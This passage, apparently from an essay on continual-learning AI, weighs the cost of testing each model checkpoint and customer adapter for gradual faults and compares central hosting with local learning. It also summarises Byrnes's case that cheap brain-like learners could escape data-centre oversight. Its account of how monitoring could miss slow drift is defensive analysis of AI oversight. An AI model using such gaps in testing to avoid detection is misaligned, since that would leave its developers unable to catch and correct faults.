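The rate doubles in about a week and is 17 times as high after 30 days. By the method used earlier for ordinary updates, a host would need about 400 million conversations with each version to detect a 2% rise from one checkpoint to the next. A service as large as ChatGPT, with 50,000 conversations a minute, would collect only 15 million in five hours, so each update would look harmless. A comparison with the version from 30 days earlier would need fewer than 6,000 conversations with each version, if someone recognised the fault. A host should therefore test every checkpoint against a fixed older version as well as the previous one.

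Storing the old versions is the easy part. For 1 million customers with adapters of 100 MB each, one daily snapshot takes 100 terabytes:

1,000,000 × 100 MB × 30 days = 3 petabytes

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 30 snapshots would cost $60,000 a month, or 6 cents per customer. If every customer had a full copy of a one-terabyte model instead, storing the snapshots would cost $600 million a month, 10,000 times as much.

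Testing the adapters costs much more than storing them. If the host gives each of the million adapters 1,000 short prompts a day, it must produce and check a billion answers. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed $1 per million tokens, that costs $500,000 a day, about 250 times as much as storage. Each test of an agent costs more than a short prompt. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives an average price of $0.44 per coding task for Composer 2.5. At that price, running even one task per adapter each day would cost $440,000, although a host would pay less to run its own model.

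A host could instead test a random sample, but this could miss faults, as the test prompts for a patch can. If the host found no faults in 3,000 adapters, it could be 95% confident only that no more than about 1,000 of the million were faulty. It could reduce the risk by testing adapters more often if they have changed unusually fast or control money or machinery.

Byrnes argues that even a perfect test of an AI that learns continuously covers only what it can do that day, because it might later work out something it failed to understand during the test. A developer can test a model with fixed weights for the ability to design a weapon before releasing it. If the model keeps learning after release, the developer would have to repeat the test or limit what the model may learn between tests.

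### What favours central hosting and what works against it

Cost is probably the strongest reason for large models that learn from experience to stay in data centres. A company that bought hardware to run a large model for one hour a day would leave it idle for the other 23, while a host can use its processors for other customers during those hours.

Pooling experience also helps the host. A firm whose coding agents process 20 million tokens a day would take 50 days to collect a billion tokens, whereas Cursor collects several billion in each five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues say that user feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress, so a model trained this way on one firm's data would improve much more slowly.

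Developers also have a commercial reason to host these systems centrally, since hosting keeps what a system has learned out of rivals' reach and gives the developer new data that rivals don't have.

Robots may need to run a model locally to avoid delay, but developers can still train that model centrally. A warehouse robot could use a fixed local copy during the day, upload its experience at night and receive new weights in the morning. Its developer could test those weights before sending them. Avoiding delay is therefore a reason for local learning only when the robot has to adapt at once, for instance after damage to one of its arms.

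Privacy is a better argument for keeping the learning itself local. An agent that follows someone's health for years would build a more revealing record than any single conversation, and its adapter might preserve parts of that record even after the host deleted the conversations. National control is another reason to keep learning local. After the US order of June 2026, a foreign government might want its hospitals' learning agents in its own data centres. Someone in that country could still monitor and stop the agents, but the American developer might not be able to.

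Models that learn narrow tasks may move out of central data centres sooner because they need less computing. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes an MVTec feature that lets factory vision software adapt as production changes. A fault in such a system might let defective parts through, but the system can't write malicious code or persuade people.

At present costs, the most capable models that learn from experience seem likely to stay on servers that developers or large cloud companies control, with adapters or memories for individual customers. That could change quickly if someone found a much cheaper way for models to learn.

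### Byrnes's case for cheap learners

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says he believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He doesn't defend this belief in the post, but asks what would follow if a different kind of AI reached it instead.

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units that seem to run much the same learning process. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple method of general learning exists and that researchers haven't found it yet.

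He guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He also expects that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of further research, which might mean two years or almost no time. He thinks the new method is "probably 5–25 years" away, but has little confidence in that estimate.

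If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments would gain little by watching large data centres. Keeping any one set of weights secret would matter less, because anyone who knew the method could train a new set. A developer might still keep its own learner on a few machines, where it could switch off every copy, but that would not affect learners that other people had built.

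The estimates of computing power differ enormously. The table assumes ten data-centre processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Estimate of the computing needed for training | Operations | Time on ten processors |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, one-thousandth of GPT-4's training | 2 × 10²² | 58 days |
| A commenter's rough figure for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 2.4 years |
| *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, about as much as GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 158 years |

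The middle estimate, from a comment on Byrnes's post, puts the price of that much computing at roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years. Many companies could afford either price. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* reaches its higher estimate partly because a brain moves a lot of data between its parts as it computes, while graphics processors calculate hundreds of times faster than they can fetch data from memory. It also predicts that superintelligence would need far more computing than GPT-4 did.

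Another commenter objects that weaker and less efficient versions of the new method would come first, and that somebody with a huge cluster would then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early versions with language models, which would make progress more gradual. The commenter adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of research to become as good as they are.

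Byrnes replies that the new method would attract attention only when it did something language models can't, and that by then researchers would have nearly finished. He thinks adding imitation would hinder this kind of learning, because an imitator learns to repeat a remark it doesn't understand instead of asking what it means, as a person would.

The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient learner is possible. It is weaker evidence that one graphics card would be enough, since nobody knows which of the brain's operations a computer would have to copy. It also doesn't show that the first successful version would need little computing power, so the objection about early versions is strong. Developers with large data centres may well build one first, but their lead could be short, and a capable learner might help others find a method that needs less computing power.

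A possibility between these views is that continual learning will be added to today's kind of model rather than replace it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* raises the question of how new a new kind of AI would have to be, since today's models came from a series of additions such as the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If continual learning is the next addition, models that use it will probably still need large data centres.

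### Evidence that would favour each arrangement

Cursor's account is direct evidence that a company can host a shared learner and update it several times a day. Google's keyboard is direct evidence that small models can learn on phones. This section's claims about where general-purpose learners would run are inferences from present costs and incentives, and Byrnes's forecast also depends on a discovery that nobody has reported.

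| Arrangement | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One shared learner | Pooled feedback keeps improving the model for most customers, and updates don't erase older skills or safety training |
| Shared model with adapters or memories | Customers gain much more from learning about their own work than from pooled updates, and can keep that learning when the host replaces the shared model |
| Separate learners | A system becomes highly capable from one user's experience on a few processors, or customers pay the extra cost of training on site |

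Researchers could test the case for separate learners before anyone builds a superintelligence by giving a new learning method the same tasks, data and hardware as a language model and measuring how much each improves. If the new method repeatedly learned unfamiliar professional work with a thousandth of the computation, Byrnes's forecast would be much more credible. Success at a simple game would be weaker evidence, because systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, have long been superhuman at games without being able to do other work.

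Falling processor prices alone would be ambiguous evidence, because they make it easier for customers to train models on their own hardware but also let a host serve more customers. Seeing which customers still train on their own hardware when a hosted learning model costs the same would be more informative. If even hospitals and banks preferred the hosted model, privacy would be a weaker reason to train locally than it now appears.
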